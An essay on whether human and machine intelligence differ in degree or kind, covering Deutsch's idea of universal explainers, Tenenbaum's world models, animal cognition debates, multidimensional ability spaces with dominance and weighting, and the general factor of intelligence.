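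Deutsch thinks people are universal in two ways. First, a person with a pencil, paper and enough time can carry out any program step by step, so the brain is a general-purpose computer. The Deep Dish's *Book Review* points out that this ability is not enough, because a Game Boy modified to run any program still would not write poetry. Second, people can create new explanations, and Deutsch believes that any being that can do this at all can in principle create any explanation. He calls such a being a universal explainer and guesses that there are no intermediate levels, so a system either is one or is not.

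The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees, and suggests that parts of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. In Dwarkesh Patel's *David Deutsch*, a 2022 podcast interview, Deutsch answers that computers can supply any speed or memory we lack. He adds that if we lack some special piece of brain, engineers could build a device that computes the same signals and connect it to the brain we have. In the book he says that claiming no such aid would help amounts to claiming that the world cannot be explained, which he likens to belief in the supernatural.

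That last inference is hasty. Dogs cannot understand chess, though chess is not supernatural, and there could likewise be things that another kind of mind could explain and ours could not. Deutsch's argument about the device is better, but it shows only that a person with the device could understand such things, and that person might be very different from anyone alive.

### Reaching a threshold by small steps

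A gradual change in how a system works can cause a sudden jump in what it can do. If each person who learns to make fire teaches 0.9 others on average, the expected number of learners in the fiftieth round of teaching is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 for each person who started, so the skill almost certainly dies out. If people become slightly better at learning and each teaches 1.1 others, the number is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A smooth improvement in learning that raises the average from 0.9 to 1.1 therefore determines whether a culture can accumulate knowledge.

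Deutsch accepts that small changes can cause a jump to universality, and he expects AGI to arise through such a jump from something much less powerful. This is hard to reconcile with his claim, in his talk in Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. If a weak system can be one small change away from universality, nobody can tell from its weakness how far away it is. Deutsch could reply that AI companies resemble people adding more and more letters to Roman numerals, which would never have led to place value. This may be true, but he needs a reason to think that their method is like that.

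He also can't rely on machines' failure to produce new explanations. On his account, our ancestors were able to create explanations for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing, because their cultures trained children never to deviate from tradition. He treats the Enlightenment as a turning point, though Strange Loop Canon's *Gradualist Progress and The Beginning of Infinity* asks whether it was a sudden step or a gradual result of earlier developments. Either way, if people could have the full ability and show so little of it for so long, a system's failure to produce new explanations is weak evidence that it can't.

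### In principle and in practice

Patel asks Deutsch whether people at the lowest level of literacy could have created the theory of quantum computing. In one survey, between 21% and 24% of Americans were at that level and could not do such things as find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch says they could have, except for those with brain damage. He attributes the difference to knowledge, interests and culture, which he calls software. He compares these people to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin and has a brain capable of learning it, but will never want it enough to do the work.

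Patel then brings up identical twins who grew up in different families. Their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on two different days, which suggests that the brain they inherited matters a good deal. Deutsch replies that adoptive parents may unconsciously respond to some trait that the twins share, and that correlations are everywhere. This is possible, but an explanation that relies on an unidentified trait is very easy to vary, which is also what is wrong with the story about Demeter. Deutsch's view doesn't depend on this reply, because people could inherit different speeds and memory capacities and still all be universal in his sense.

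Universality is a poor guide to what anyone will achieve. A person doing one step a second without sleeping would need about 32,000 years to work through a trillion steps of a computer's calculation. Deutsch grants that we could not solve some problems about the shortest route between cities within the age of the universe, but he attributes all such limits to speed and memory, which technology can raise for us as it does for machines. Patel doubts that anyone can enlarge a brain so easily.

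A person can carry out every step of a long calculation correctly without understanding what it is about. To understand an explanation, a person has to hold enough of it in mind to see how the parts fit together, and some explanations might be too big for that. Critics of Deutsch conclude that a large enough difference in degree becomes a difference in kind. Whether people or machines make the discoveries of the next fifty years may depend more on speed and memory than on whether both have the same range in principle.

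### Could a trained program guess and criticise?

Deutsch places existing AI across the gap from people mainly because its makers fix its goal. He writes that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing designed one in 1948 has come from narrowing the search to moves likely to win. A person can also decide to lose, to play for the most interesting position, or to invent another game. Deutsch agrees that the quest for understanding is a search through a space of ideas, but he says the goals of the search are also ideas, which the thinker creates and revises along the way. He concludes that nobody could specify in advance what a thinking program should output, so programmers will have to give up training programs to meet a testable objective.

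In the LessWrong discussion of Deutsch's essay *Creative blocks*, one reader replied that creativity has to be some form of search, and that experience with similar problems makes the search more efficient. Deutsch agrees that creativity is a form of search, so they differ only over where the goals come from.

Patel offered a cat as a counterexample. It wants to open a door, works out that it can climb on to a worktop and jump on to the handle, and tries it. Deutsch thinks the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for dealing with unfamiliar surroundings. He compares the cat to a wolf chasing a rabbit through a pattern of trees it has never seen before, where another wolf would do the same thing. He says animals cannot tell a story about a wolf, and that telling a story is the same kind of activity as forming an explanation. Language models have since learned to write fluent stories,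 so either storytelling is a poor sign of creativity or these models have some creativity.

Deutsch's own account of human origins raises a stronger objection. Natural selection also applies a fixed criterion, the number of copies a gene leaves, and it produced people who choose their own goals, including some who choose to have no children. Deutsch thinks evolution favoured faithfully imitating elders rather than innovating, and that our ancestors became able to create explanations because complex imitation is impossible without understanding. If selection for imitation could produce that ability, training a program to imitate what people write might produce it too.

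Deutsch could answer that predicting text does not require understanding. He says that apes copy simple actions using inborn tricks, and that this works only up to a limited complexity. A language model might have learned a much larger collection of tricks. Whether that is all it has learned is an empirical question about what trained programs can do, and the fact that their training had a fixed objective does not settle it.

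### Why Deutsch distrusts tests

Deutsch does not think anyone can test for thinking the way engineers test software. He argues that the Turing test needs a judge who can already think, and that there is no reason to expect a program that fools the judge for longer to be closer to being a person. He also thinks independence of mind can't be tested. His example is a school that makes disobedience a compulsory subject, with an exam at the end of term that pupils would have to obey to take. He still shares Turing's expectation that we will know an AGI when we see one.

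On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the physicist David Deutsch to imagine that a future model called GPT-8 figured out quantum gravity, the theory physicists still lack that would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics. If the model could also tell the story of how it did so, which problems it was thinking about, and why it decided to work on them, would that be AGI? Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it* quotes Altman's wording. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch answered, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his reason. Deutsch holds that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that thinking is primarily a matter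 of choosing one's motivations.

Windows Central objects that a program could solve quantum gravity without mastering many other subjects. This doesn't undermine Deutsch's view, since a universal explainer is something that could learn medicine, whether or not it has. The program's story of why it chose the problem is weaker evidence, because a model that has read thousands of scientists' memoirs could write a convincing one even if its makers had made the choice. We would have to rely mostly on the discovery and on records of how the work began.

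Deutsch's answer would be refuted if a program trained on testable objectives met Altman's conditions, because the method he says programmers must abandon would then have worked. Popper thought a theory should be open to refutation, so this counts in favour of Deutsch's theory, though it is not evidence that the theory is true.

### A missing component

Others believe in a gap without believing in universality. They think present AI lacks a particular part that human minds have. Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist at MIT, argues in *Language Is Not All You Need*, published in *Daedalus*, that the missing part is a world model that exists before language does.

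Mice have no language or huge store of training text, and their brains are about a thousand times smaller than ours, but they learn to move through a space and handle the objects in it. Children also reason about objects and people before they can talk. Tenenbaum infers that brains are built from the start to model the world, estimate what their actions would lead to, and pick actions whose likely rewards outweigh the drawbacks. Language then makes this much more powerful. He calls the human route "growing up" and the industry's route "scaling up", because companies start with a simple mechanism for predicting patterns and hope that everything else will emerge as they add data and computing power. He thinks this explains why AI systems' abilities are so uneven. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 100% on a very hard contest for American high-school students but less than 75% on one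 for third and fourth graders.

His best example is a tower of blocks. People can glance at a picture of one and say how likely it is to fall. Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick built a program that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and runs it forward in a rough physics simulator like those in video games. If the tower fell in eight of ten runs, the program would estimate an 80% chance that it would fall. Its estimates closely matched people's, and nobody had trained it on towers. It could also estimate whether a bump to the table would knock off more red blocks or more yellow ones. Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues reported in January 2025 that language models with vision could name the colours of the blocks but matched people's judgments of stability poorly.

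Tenenbaum's group then combined the two kinds of system. Their prototype reads about canoe races ("Val and Gale lost to Sam and Kay") and judges how strong each player is. A language model suggests in ordinary words what might affect the results and turns the suggestions into a small program. Probabilistic inference on that program then estimates each player's strength. When the researchers added that one player had a stomach virus, the system extended its model to include illness, and its judgments were closer to people's than those of a language model alone. Tenenbaum calls this work preliminary. He also admits that, although nobody programs a child, researchers wrote at least part of the code by hand in the fields where such models predict people best.

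Newer models still have trouble understanding scenes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, describes Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark of 522 questions about what pictures and videos imply without showing, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People got 93.1% right and GPT-6 Astra, the best system, got 53.6%. On questions about physical and spatial logic, the scores were 94.9% and 53.6%. This fits Tenenbaum's view, but the two most common mistakes, missing a decisive detail and misidentifying a person or object, made up 41% of the failures. These look more like errors of seeing than a lack of any model of the world. Clark is more struck by how much language models can do in tasks that many people thought would need a different sort of AI.

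Tenenbaum and Deutsch disagree about what is missing. Tenenbaum puts Bayesian inference at the core of thought, while Deutsch says it cannot produce a new idea. In the canoe prototype, the new ideas come from the language model, which Tenenbaum considers insufficient by itself, and the Bayesian inference does something like what Deutsch calls criticism. Together they form a crude version of his conjecture and criticism, though people still choose the question.

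A gap caused by a missing component also need not be permanent. Engineers can add the component, as Tenenbaum is trying to do, or training might produce it without anyone designing it. He calls scaling up a bet worth making, at least for someone with a trillion dollars.

### The older dispute about animals

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that the difference between the minds of people and animals is "one of degree and not of kind". Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argued in *Darwin's mistake* (2008) that he was wrong. They accept that people evolved from other animals by small steps, but think those steps led to a profound break in how minds work.

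Penn and his co-authors say that both people and animals are good at noticing relations they can perceive, such as one object being bigger than another. They think only people can reason about relations between relations. A preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though nests and doghouses look nothing alike. Penn and his co-authors compare human thought to a physical symbol system, which combines symbols according to the roles they play, the way English grammar distinguishes "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

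One objection is that animals pass tests that seem to require this. In one test, an animal that sees a pair of identical objects, AA, has to choose BB over CD, and an animal that sees EF has to choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed it, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with larger arrays. Penn and his co-authors reply that an animal could pass by judging how much variety each display contains, without any concept of sameness.

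They support this with an experiment by Fagot and colleagues on two baboons and two people. Each display had 16 icons, all alike or all different, and both species learned the task. The experimenters then cut the sample display to two icons. People did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same but fell to chance when the icons were different. Entropy explains the pattern, because sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits and sixteen different ones have 4 bits, a difference that is easy to detect. Two different icons have only 1 bit, which is much closer to 0, but most people treat any difference as "different".

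Two baboons are a small sample, and Penn and his colleagues acknowledge that variety does not explain everything, since baboons can also learn to group objects by whether they have eaten them. MindBlog's *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds* (2008) reports that most of the published commentators vigorously opposed Penn and his colleagues, and that several cited flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds. *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (Wasserman, 2008) suggests that animals might reach more advanced relational thought if they had the experiences that prepare children for it.

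The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf gave a different kind of reply in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008). He thinks there seems to be a discontinuity between humans and other animals because all our closest relatives, such as the Neanderthals, are extinct. In a row of villages, neighbours may understand each other's dialects even though people at opposite ends do not. If everyone in the middle villages died, a visitor would find two separate languages. Similarly, a gap between the minds that exist today is not good evidence that nothing could lie between them. Suddendorf also thought it premature to trace every difference to one trait.

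The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Penn and his co-authors define the discontinuity as a difference in the *degree* to which people and animals approximate a symbol system. *Darwin's triumph* (2008), their response to commentators, says their hypothesis is nearer to Darwin's views than to those of many of their contemporaries. In a passage quoted in Penn's *why are we so odd* (2011), Darwin calls the difference "enormous" and says it would remain immense even if somebody had improved an ape as much as breeders have changed the dog from the wolf.

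### Are people general at all?

Those who believe in a gap in favour of people assume that human intelligence is unusually general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and colleagues, disputes this. It argues that evolution specialised people for surviving in the physical world, and that we feel general because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. Walking seems easy to us and chess seems hard, but for computers the reverse is true. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, yet programs that beat him easily are not particularly difficult to write. The paper concludes that he is good at chess only by human standards.

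Demis Hassabis objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. He says brains are "extremely general" because a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. This is the first half of Deutsch's argument. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of generality, because real brains have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

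The sliver is certainly tiny. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ten-by-ten grids of black and white squares, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and writing down a typical rule for sorting them into two groups takes one bit per grid. A brain that could store 10¹⁵ bits would have less than a million-billionth of the space needed for one such rule. No computer on Earth could store it either, and since a typical rule has no pattern, there would be nothing in it to understand. In this sense nothing physical is general, so the argument does not show a difference between people and machines.

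Carlsen's case depends on whether tools count. Without them, no amount of training would let him play like a computer. But people wrote the chess programs, just as they built sonar although they cannot navigate by echoes as bats do. Deutsch counts what people can do with their tools, and quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. Goldfeder and his co-authors count what people can learn to do themselves. They would replace AGI with the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and to fill gaps in human abilities. They would measure it by how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

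Even if no mind is perfectly general, some are far more general than others. People can learn surgery, bookkeeping and the violin, while chimpanzees can learn none of them, either because they lack some ability that people have or because they have much less of one that both share. Someone who agrees with Darwin that minds differ in degree can therefore still expect the differences to be immense, and has no reason to suppose that people are the upper limit. A machine could be as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch rules this out because he thinks people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any other mind can. But he assumes that people will be able to add as much speed and memory to their own brains as the machine has.

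## Can human and machine abilities be placed in one space?

An ability space has one axis for each ability, and each person or machine is a point whose coordinates are its scores. People who argue about a gap between minds often picture a single scale instead, with machines and people at different heights on it. If one student scores 60 in arithmetic and 90 in drawing, and another scores 80 and 50, they are the points (60, 90) and (80, 50), and neither is above the other. A realistic ability space would have far more axes but work the same way.

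### From a ladder to a space

The philosopher Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan explains that Sloman's phrase covers the minds that have evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build.

In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (1996), Sloman later distinguishes design space, the ways a system could work, from niche space, the sets of requirements it might have to meet. A newborn deer can soon run with the herd, while a human baby is helpless but may grow up to be a quantum physicist. Each design suits its own niche, and Sloman thinks it silly to argue about which requirement is correct. *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2008) adds that a comparison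 of designs can describe their strengths and weaknesses in various conditions, as a good consumer report does, without producing a number or a ranking. An ability space is simpler than this scheme because it records only how well each system meets each requirement, not how the system works.

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) used the idea to attack the expectation that AI would soon be smarter than people. He complains that technical people treat intelligence like loudness, as a single quantity that rises from small animals to geniuses and beyond. He asks how anyone would rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla on such a scale. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. A commentary on Kelly's essay in The New Atlantis adds that dogs read human voices and gestures in ways that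 chimpanzees cannot, and that many birds use tools, which dogs cannot. Kelly puts human intelligence in a corner of the space, not at the centre.

### Familiar and strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) develop the idea more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The requirement to use information presumably excludes things like a stone wall, which keeps out the wind without using any. An intelligence is more general if it achieves a broader range of goals in a broader range of environments.

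This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel refuse to combine the results into one score. They treat each type of goal in each type of environment as a separate dimension, so 100 types of goal in 100 types of environment would give 10,000 dimensions. There is also no definitive way to divide goals and environments into types. Catching a ball could count as one goal, or as three if catching it in daylight, in a gale and under water are counted separately.

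They make two kinds of complaint about the single scale. The first concerns its usual landmark, human-level intelligence. People have moved this landmark, for example by ceasing to count chess once machines mastered it. It is also vague, since one reasonable model might score a system's intelligence at 3.56 while an equally reasonable model would give a very different score. It's not obvious why people should be the landmark instead of apes. People pick up languages easily, but they reason poorly about abstract propositions, have a very small working memory and soon lose skills they do not practise.

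Chilson and Schwitzgebel's second complaint is that the scale may not measure anything real. Recognising objects in a cluttered room, grasping a cup with five fingers and noticing that a friend is upset all take intelligence, but they may have little in common with solving verbal puzzles. They accept that someone could combine these abilities into one score, but they think the combination would exist only in our theories.

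Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls an AI a savant system if it far exceeds people in some abilities and falls well short in others. Schneider warns that people who expect AI to behave just like a person before superintelligence arrives might not notice it coming. On this view, superintelligence is like a summit that hikers can reach by different paths, though each must pass the three-quarter mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further, because they don't think there is a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

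Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose replacing "subhuman" and "superhuman" with "familiar" and "strange". An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it thinks like us. It is outwardly familiar if it acts like us on tasks that take intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. The Turing test checks only outward familiarity, and only in conversation. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate. They call AI the strangest intelligence we have met, since it has no such needs and did not evolve. They admit that the terms are human-centred, but think it is better to say so than to hide it in a scale that looks objective. The terms also depend on who "we" are, because a hunter-gatherer's way of thinking may seem strange to a university student in California.

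Schwitzgebel explained in an earlier blog post, *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023), why strange minds should make strange mistakes. The world is too complicated for any limited thinker to work through fully, so every thinker relies on shortcuts, and different shortcuts fail in different places. AlphaGo made its famous 37th move in the same match in which it lost a game through errors that Go experts know to avoid. GPT-4 seemed not to account for a hot skillet cooling by the next day. People see two equal lines as unequal if the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, which might look just as stupid to a machine.

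Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can make these programs give a picture an absurd label by altering it so slightly that no person notices. Critics took this as proof that the programs had learned no real concepts. In 2019, however, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre error on its own reveals a blind spot, not a lack of intelligence. By the same rule, they argue, enthusiasts cannot infer broad ability from a high IQ score. The rule is sensible, but a system that failed at most everyday tasks would still score low on most everyday axes, however strange its way of thinking.

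### The case for one space

Someone could accept that intelligence has many dimensions and still think people and machines need separate spaces. There are three main arguments for a shared space.

Researchers can give people, animals and machines the same tasks and score them all. They have shown the same displays of icons to people and baboons, and asked people and language models about the same towers of blocks. But the same task does not always measure the same ability. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that examinations designed for people assume that the candidate has not memorised much of the internet. A bar examination may therefore measure reasoning in a lawyer but recall in a model. Mitchell adds that psychologists who study babies and animals spend years learning to design control experiments for this kind of problem, and that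 AI researchers have not generally adopted their methods.

A score also describes a system only under stated conditions. For a language model, these include its harness, the software that controls what it sees, remembers and can do during a test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that judging a language model by its performance on an unpowered server in the desert would be as unfair as a dolphin judging people by their performance in the sea. This dependence on conditions makes comparison harder, but it does not require separate spaces for human and machine abilities.

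People also differ in their profiles of abilities. Some can name the day of the week for any date across several decades, yet have disabilities that make ordinary tasks difficult. We still place them in the same space as other people, so an unusual mixture of strengths and weaknesses is not enough to put a machine in a separate one. As Mitchell says, however, a person's skill in one task often predicts skill in similar tasks, and this fails for AI. A teacher who knows a pupil's marks in algebra can roughly guess her marks in geometry. Knowing a few of a machine's scores tells us less about the rest, which is a reason to test machines on more axes.

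The third argument is that every known system is strong on some axes and weak on others. People cannot detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they would soon die in the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust. AI systems still have trouble with everyday scenes and delicate manual work. A space can represent these differences, which a single scale would hide.

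That is good evidence about the systems we have, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict from it that people will probably go on outperforming machines at some things for as long as the two have different architectures. This does not follow. Different architectures give us reason to expect different errors, but not to expect that each will always be better at something. A pocket calculator works very differently from a brain, and people are not more reliable than it at any part of ordinary arithmetic.

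### Dominance

Kelly infers from the many dimensions of intelligence that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, gives a counterexample from baseball. Playing centre field requires running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power, among other things. Every major-league centre fielder is much better at it than the reply's author, because they are better at each component skill.

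This relation is called dominance. System A dominates system B if A is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. Here are three profiles on four axes. The scores, out of 100, are invented:

| | Arithmetic | Written argument | Understanding scenes | Learning over months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person | 20 | 60 | 95 | 80 |
| AI agent | 100 | 90 | 55 | 30 |

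The AI agent, a language model that can run programs and act on a computer, dominates the calculator because it is equally good at arithmetic and better at everything else. The person does not, because the calculator is better at arithmetic. Neither the person nor the agent dominates the other.

To rank the person and the agent, we have to decide how much each axis counts. With equal weights, the agent averages 68.75 and the person 63.75. With weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% from left to right, the agent averages 56.5 and the person 74.5. Nothing in the table determines the weights. An employer who needs reports by Friday and one who needs an apprentice for ten years have good reasons to choose different ones.

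But a ranking that needs weights is not always arbitrary. If arithmetic counts for half the total and the other three axes share the rest equally, the calculator beats the person by 50 points to 49. If arithmetic counts for less, such as 40%, the person wins easily. Hardly anybody thinks arithmetic is half of intelligence, so we can say that a person is more intelligent than a calculator without agreeing on exact weights. We could likewise say that a machine is more intelligent than people if it was ahead under every weighting that anyone could seriously defend. Kelly is wrong that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, though he is right that some comparisons have no answer until somebody chooses the weights.

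Dominance also becomes harder to achieve as the number of axes grows. Suppose two systems are so evenly matched that each has a 50% chance of being ahead on any axis, independently of the others. The chance that one of them is ahead on all n axes is

2 × (1/2)ⁿ

which is 1 in 8 for four axes and 1 in 524,288 for twenty. Real abilities tend to go together, at least in people, so dominance should be more common than this suggests. Still, anyone who wants to prevent it only has to add an axis. The centre fielder stops dominating the blogger as soon as the comparison includes writing about technology policy.

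Kelly also argues that no machine will ever dominate people, because engineers always face trade-offs and a mind that does everything cannot do each thing as well as a specialist. He compares this with physical strength, where no single machine beats an average person at everything a person does, even two centuries after the industrial revolution. Trade-offs do limit the best possible machine, but a machine can beat people without being the best possible at anything. One phone can already outdo nearly everybody at arithmetic, chess and storing text, although specialised computers do each of these better. The Princeton writer expects machines to overtake people gradually, on more and more axes, with no single date when it happens.

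### Four things a gap could mean

People who say there is a gap between human and machine intelligence may be making any of four different claims about the space.

The simplest is that the two points are far apart, which is a difference in degree however great the distance. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each axis. In the table, the AI agent is 107 points from the person and 110 from the calculator, so it is about equally far from both. Distance doesn't show who is ahead, and it depends on the units. If arithmetic were marked out of 50 instead of 100, the agent would be 81 points from the person and still 110 from the calculator.

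Somebody may instead mean that the region between the two points is empty. Suddendorf explained the distance between people and apes this way, by the extinction of the species that once stood between them. An empty region can also fill up. Until recently nothing could write a fluent essay but fail to see whether a bookcase had room for more books, and now many systems are like this. An empty region is evidence of a deeper break only if there is a reason nothing could ever occupy it.

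The third claim is that no path of small steps leads from one point to the other. Sloman thought design space contained many breaks of this kind. Making a processor faster is a smooth change, he wrote, but introducing a notation that allows structures within structures to any depth is not. Extending a program from three levels of nested brackets to four still leaves it with a limit. A single rule that lets brackets contain any expression, including one with its own brackets, removes the limit, much as place value did for numerals.

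Whether a path exists also depends on which steps are allowed. Sloman suspected that nothing done to a frog's egg could make it grow into a giraffe, but he left open whether evolution could get from frogs to giraffes over many generations. Similarly, it might be impossible to reach human abilities by training a language model further, but possible by redesigning it. Tenenbaum's claim that a component is missing applies only to further training. A break in the path of improvement is a difference in kind in the sense used here, because more of the same abilities would not be enough to reach human ones.

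Finally, a difference in kind could mean that one system scores zero on some axis. The calculator scores zero for written argument and would still do so if it were a million times faster, so this is a difference in kind. Other zeros are weaker evidence of one, because a test may be too hard to register a small ability, or may present the question in a form the system cannot take in, as a printed exam does for a blind student. People score zero on some axes too, such as sensing electric fields in water. Anyone who thinks a machine's zero reveals a difference in kind has to show that it would persist as the machine's other abilities improved.

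Putting people and machines in one space does not rule out any of the four. Oslo and Reykjavik both have a latitude and a longitude, but nobody can walk from one to the other. An ability space lets people describe where a gap is and what kind it is, but only evidence about the systems can show whether the gap exists. So Chilson and Schwitzgebel can reasonably say that there is a gradual transition between narrow and general intelligence, because they define generality by the range of goals and environments. That does not show that every ability within the range comes in small steps.

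### Are minds and language models comparable at all?

Alfredo Vannacci, of the University of Florence, rejects the comparison between people and language models. His letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), responds to Chen and colleagues, who had judged both by their behaviour. He says this treats them as two black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Human intelligence is a natural phenomenon, and people formed the concept of intelligence by studying it. Nobody fully understands how the brain produces it, so when we call a person intelligent, we have no rival explanation of her behaviour. But engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically optimising the next piece of text. In Vannacci's view, that principle already explains the models' behaviour, and calling them intelligent adds nothing to the explanation. He does not think artificial general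 intelligence is impossible, but he would want evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully account for.

One objection is that engineers know how they trained the models but not how the models solve problems. Leon Bergen, one of the four people Vannacci was answering, says in Johnson's article that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged". Vannacci anticipates this objection in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, an essay in Italian, and argues that a system whose architecture and objective we know is complex, not mysterious, even if nobody can retrace the steps behind a particular answer.

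He is right that a complex system need not be mysterious, but knowing its objective explains less than he suggests. The researchers who studied modular addition knew their model's objective, and they still had to discover the method it had learned. We also know the principle of natural selection, but it does not tell us how people do algebra.

Vannacci's test is also impossible for any machine to pass, because everything a machine does follows from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour just as completely, by tracing every step in the brain, nobody would conclude that Einstein had been unintelligent. An explanation by mechanism and an explanation by purpose can both be true. When a chess program moves its bishop, the move follows from its instructions, and the program may also have made it to protect its queen.

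Part of his objection still holds. We know a lot about which abilities tend to occur together in people, and we use that knowledge whenever we judge a person from a few answers. We know much less about which abilities tend to occur together in a language model, so we are less able to infer a machine's scores on untested axes. Its scores on the tested axes can still be compared with people's.

Equal scores can also come from different processes, as they did when people and language models rated news sources. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite medical AI models that stayed accurate when key information was missing, which is suspicious, and became unstable when the cases changed slightly. Mitchell describes a neural network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions very accurately. It relied partly on whether the picture contained a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant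 lesions often included one.

Suppose the network and a dermatologist both get 90 out of 100 photographs right, which puts them at the same point on that axis. If the dermatologist still gets 90 on photographs without rulers but the network gets 60, they are 30 points apart on a new axis. So a difference in process can appear in the ability space if it affects performance somewhere and somebody tests for it. If the processes differ but the performance never does, the ability space cannot show the difference but Sloman's design space can, which is the reason to keep the two spaces separate.

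The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues that human intelligence depends on bodies and on cooperation, so testing individuals misses its foundation. But a space can have axes for bodily skill and cooperation, and a point in it can represent either a person or a team. Testers do have to say whether they are placing a person alone, a person with a library or a whole research group, because each will have a different profile.

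The axes come from people, and this limitation is harder to remove. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which human observers cannot make sense of an alien intelligence, and suggests that another mind might divide up the world by different distinctions from ours. The image classifiers were a small case of this, since they used features that no person had thought to name. An unknown ability would not change any comparison on the known axes, but a claim of dominance would hold only for the abilities somebody has listed. That is usually enough for people who want to know whether a machine can do their job.

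## Can one number say how intelligent a system is?

Describing a system in an ability space takes many numbers, but people usually want one. Schools rank pupils by their average marks, psychologists report an IQ, and technology companies announce a new model by its place in a league table. A single number loses less information the more closely abilities rise and fall together.

### The general factor in people

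In people, mental abilities are fairly closely related. People with large vocabularies also tend to solve spatial puzzles better, remember more and work faster. Psychologists measure this relationship by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise in perfect step and 0 when neither helps to predict the other. The average correlation between different mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to figures collected in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

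Factor analysis summarises this pattern. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that vocabulary and puzzles correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and arithmetic at 0.48, and puzzles and arithmetic at 0.42. Factor analysis asks whether one hidden quantity could account for all three figures. If it could, each test would have its own correlation with that quantity, known as its loading, and the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for arithmetic fit exactly:

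0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of that test's variation associated with the hidden quantity. Averaging the squares gives the share for the whole set of tests, here (0.64 + 0.49 + 0.36) / 3, or about 50%.

The hidden quantity is called the general factor. Ilić and Gignac report that researchers have found one in orangutans, dogs and deer as well as in people, and that in people it usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores. Narrower abilities and measurement error account for the rest. An IQ score therefore predicts someone's average over many mental tests well, but predicts their score on any one test much less well.

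### What the factor leaves unexplained

The general factor could reflect a single property of the brain, such as how efficiently its cells communicate, but factor analysis can produce one even if no such property exists, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. If the mind consisted of 100 small, unrelated components, and each test drew on 50 of them picked at random, two tests would share about 25 components. Their scores would therefore correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5, which is roughly what psychologists find. Factor analysis of these scores would produce a strong general factor, although no component is more general than the others.

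Something outside the system can also produce a factor. Expensive cars tend to accelerate faster, brake better and have more comfortable seats, so a factor analysis of cars would find a general factor of car quality. This factor mostly reflects how much the maker spent and doesn't correspond to any part of the car.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly complains that the leading theory of human abilities describes how they cluster without explaining why. He suggests that abilities stay together because people compensate for weaknesses, as when someone whose working memory suffers under stress relies more on what she already knows. That is plausible, but the correlations fit Thomson's account just as well.

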